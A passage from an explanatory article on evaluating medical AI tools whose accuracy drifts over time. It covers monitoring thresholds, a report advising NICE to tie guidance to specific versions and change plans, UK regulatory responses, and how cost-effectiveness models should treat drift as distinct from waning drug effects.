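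Fosset and colleagues instead favour the adaptive platform trial, a permanent trial under one set of rules in which researchers can add a new version of a model as another arm and retire an old one. They also set out when monitoring should lead to a trial. If calibration drifts within agreed limits and patients are unaffected, the hospital keeps monitoring. If performance falls in a way that could harm patients, the hospital corrects the model and runs a trial that measures both its accuracy and patients' outcomes. After a major failure, or a change in the definition of the disease, the hospital should switch the tool off until a full trial shows that it works. Fosset and colleagues would allow monitoring without a trial only for low-risk models that have held up in outside tests and behave stably. Their framework is drawn from the literature, and its thresholds have not yet been shown to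 work in a hospital.

### Advice to NICE

An HTA agency faces the same difficulty as a trial team, because its guidance may outlast the version it assessed. Hill and colleagues at the University of Sheffield wrote a February 2026 report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, which provides research to the agency. They focus on what they call frontier AI, technology that behaves more like an evolving service than a fixed product. Their main example is an assistant built into patient records that drafts notes and retrieves information, and that its supplier can change remotely. They sort their twelve recommendations by how easily NICE could adopt them, and the table lists those most relevant to change over time.

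| Recommendation | What it would involve | Feasibility, in their judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifecycle economic models | Costs of monitoring and updates, and changes in use, over the tool's life | High |
| Assess clinicians and AI together | Evidence on training, overrides and over-reliance | High |
| Tie guidance to a version | The recommendation covers one version, set-up and use, with triggers for review | Moderate |
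| Conditional recommendations | Access while the NHS collects evidence, with rules for stopping | Moderate |
| Evidence plan for the UK | Agreed outcomes and data sources for following the tool in use | Moderate |
| Change plans | The manufacturer says in advance which updates it expects and how it will test them | Low |
| Full description of the system | The model, its instructions, data sources, safeguards and links to other software | Low |

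The triggers for review would include a new patient group, a new role in care, more autonomy and signs of declining performance. Hill and colleagues describe a triage tool that flags urgent patients for a clinician to review. Its supplier or a hospital could later set it to prioritise appointments automatically or to skip the clinician's review for lower-risk patients. The product name would stay the same, but evidence from the original use would be of little help in judging the safety or cost of the new one.

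The change plan draws on the predetermined change control plans that regulators use. NICE would use the plan to decide which updates call for a review, but would not approve the plan itself. Conditional recommendations would follow the example of the Cancer Drugs Fund, through which the NHS pays for promising cancer medicines while it collects more evidence.

The ranking puts lifecycle modelling in the easiest group but the information it depends on in harder ones. An analyst can include the cost of updates straight away, but needs a change plan or a record of versions to estimate how they will affect accuracy. In the near term, adopting only the easy recommendations would mostly improve the cost side of evaluations. Because the focus is on evolving services, a locked screening tool like the example would mostly fall outside the definition, although its accuracy can drift too.

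Conditional use suits the example tool well. After two years at full cost, including integration, the clinic would be ahead by $0.5m without drift and $0.3m with two-point drift. One clinic could not estimate the drift rate reliably from its own patients, but a national review that pooled data from many clinics could. If it did so within those two years, each clinic could choose the right retraining policy and expect the full $1.5m.

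Hill and colleagues' report carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and that NICE may take account of them but does not have to. NICE seems not to have published a formal reply. The nearest thing is its delivery plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, which does not mention the report. In the plan, NICE promises to help shape "the approaches to evaluating dynamic AI products" that year and to keep its processes suitable for adaptive systems, but it does not describe a method for either. NICE had published 17 evaluations of AI-based medical devices since 2023.

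NICE already makes some conditional recommendations for AI. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) lists three tools for reading brain scans after a suspected stroke, one for assessing skin lesions and five that mark possible polyps during colonoscopy. The new steps would be to tie such guidance to a specific version of each tool and to agree in advance what triggers a review.

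British regulators are moving faster, though on safety rather than value for money. In September, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator (MHRA), set out proposals by a commission of doctors and other experts. Its first chapter covers regulation over a product's whole life. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The MHRA also opened a new phase of AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate AI devices, according to Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). This phase covers surveillance after a device reaches the market. If manufacturers have to collect surveillance data for the regulator, analysts could use them to fill in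 *S* for later years.

No agency elsewhere appears to require evaluations to let accuracy vary. Hill and colleagues cite a 2025 watch list from Canada's Drug Agency, which covers technologies and concerns but does not set out an evaluation method. They also cite INAHTA, the international network of HTA agencies, which recommends continued monitoring of disruptive technologies with data from routine use. Agencies have some interest in the subject, since staff of the Dutch and Swedish agencies helped write CHEERS-AI and the lead author of the STARD proposal works at Ontario Health.

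### Missing data, guessed rates and waning medicines

Analysts who hold accuracy constant usually have no data from later years, which is a fair reason, but the break-even calculation doesn't need that data. The analyst reports that the example tool stops paying for itself if accuracy falls by two points a year, and the payer judges whether that is likely. The clinic can use the same figure to decide how precise its monitoring has to be.

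Guessing a drift rate is riskier, because a guess can do more harm than a static assumption. Suppose an analyst assumes, without evidence, that a tool loses two points a year. At full cost and without retraining, the example tool then looks worth nothing, and the payer may turn it down. If the true drift is zero, the clinic misses a net benefit of $2.0m. A payer who assumes no drift and buys a tool that loses two points a year breaks even. The static assumption is the costlier mistake if drift exceeds four points a year in this example, or if the assumption leads the clinic never to retrain the tool. A manufacturer could also choose a convenient rate, or claim that its tool will learn, and nobody could disprove it at the time. An agency could limit this problem by setting the same few drift rates for every product in a field and accepting a better rate only with measurements from two or more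 dates.

HTA already deals with benefits that fade, so some economists may see little new here. Hill and colleagues point out that NICE often assumes the effect of cancer immunotherapy wanes, and that it uses scenario analysis to test different rates of waning. They conclude that most of the problems AI raises are familiar and that the main difference is how readily the product itself can change after the agency has assessed it.

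The existing methods help, but waning and drift depend on time in different ways. A medicine's effect wanes with the time since a patient started treatment, so a patient who starts in year five can expect the same benefit as one who started in year one. Drift depends on calendar time, so everyone screened in year five gets the less accurate tool, including first-time patients. If an analyst enters drift as a waning effect in a model of one group of patients, the model reduces the benefit for people whose disease the tool has already found and still applies first-year accuracy to those not yet screened. A clinic can also reverse drift by paying for an update, so the evaluation has to compare update schedules as well as comparing the tool with usual care.
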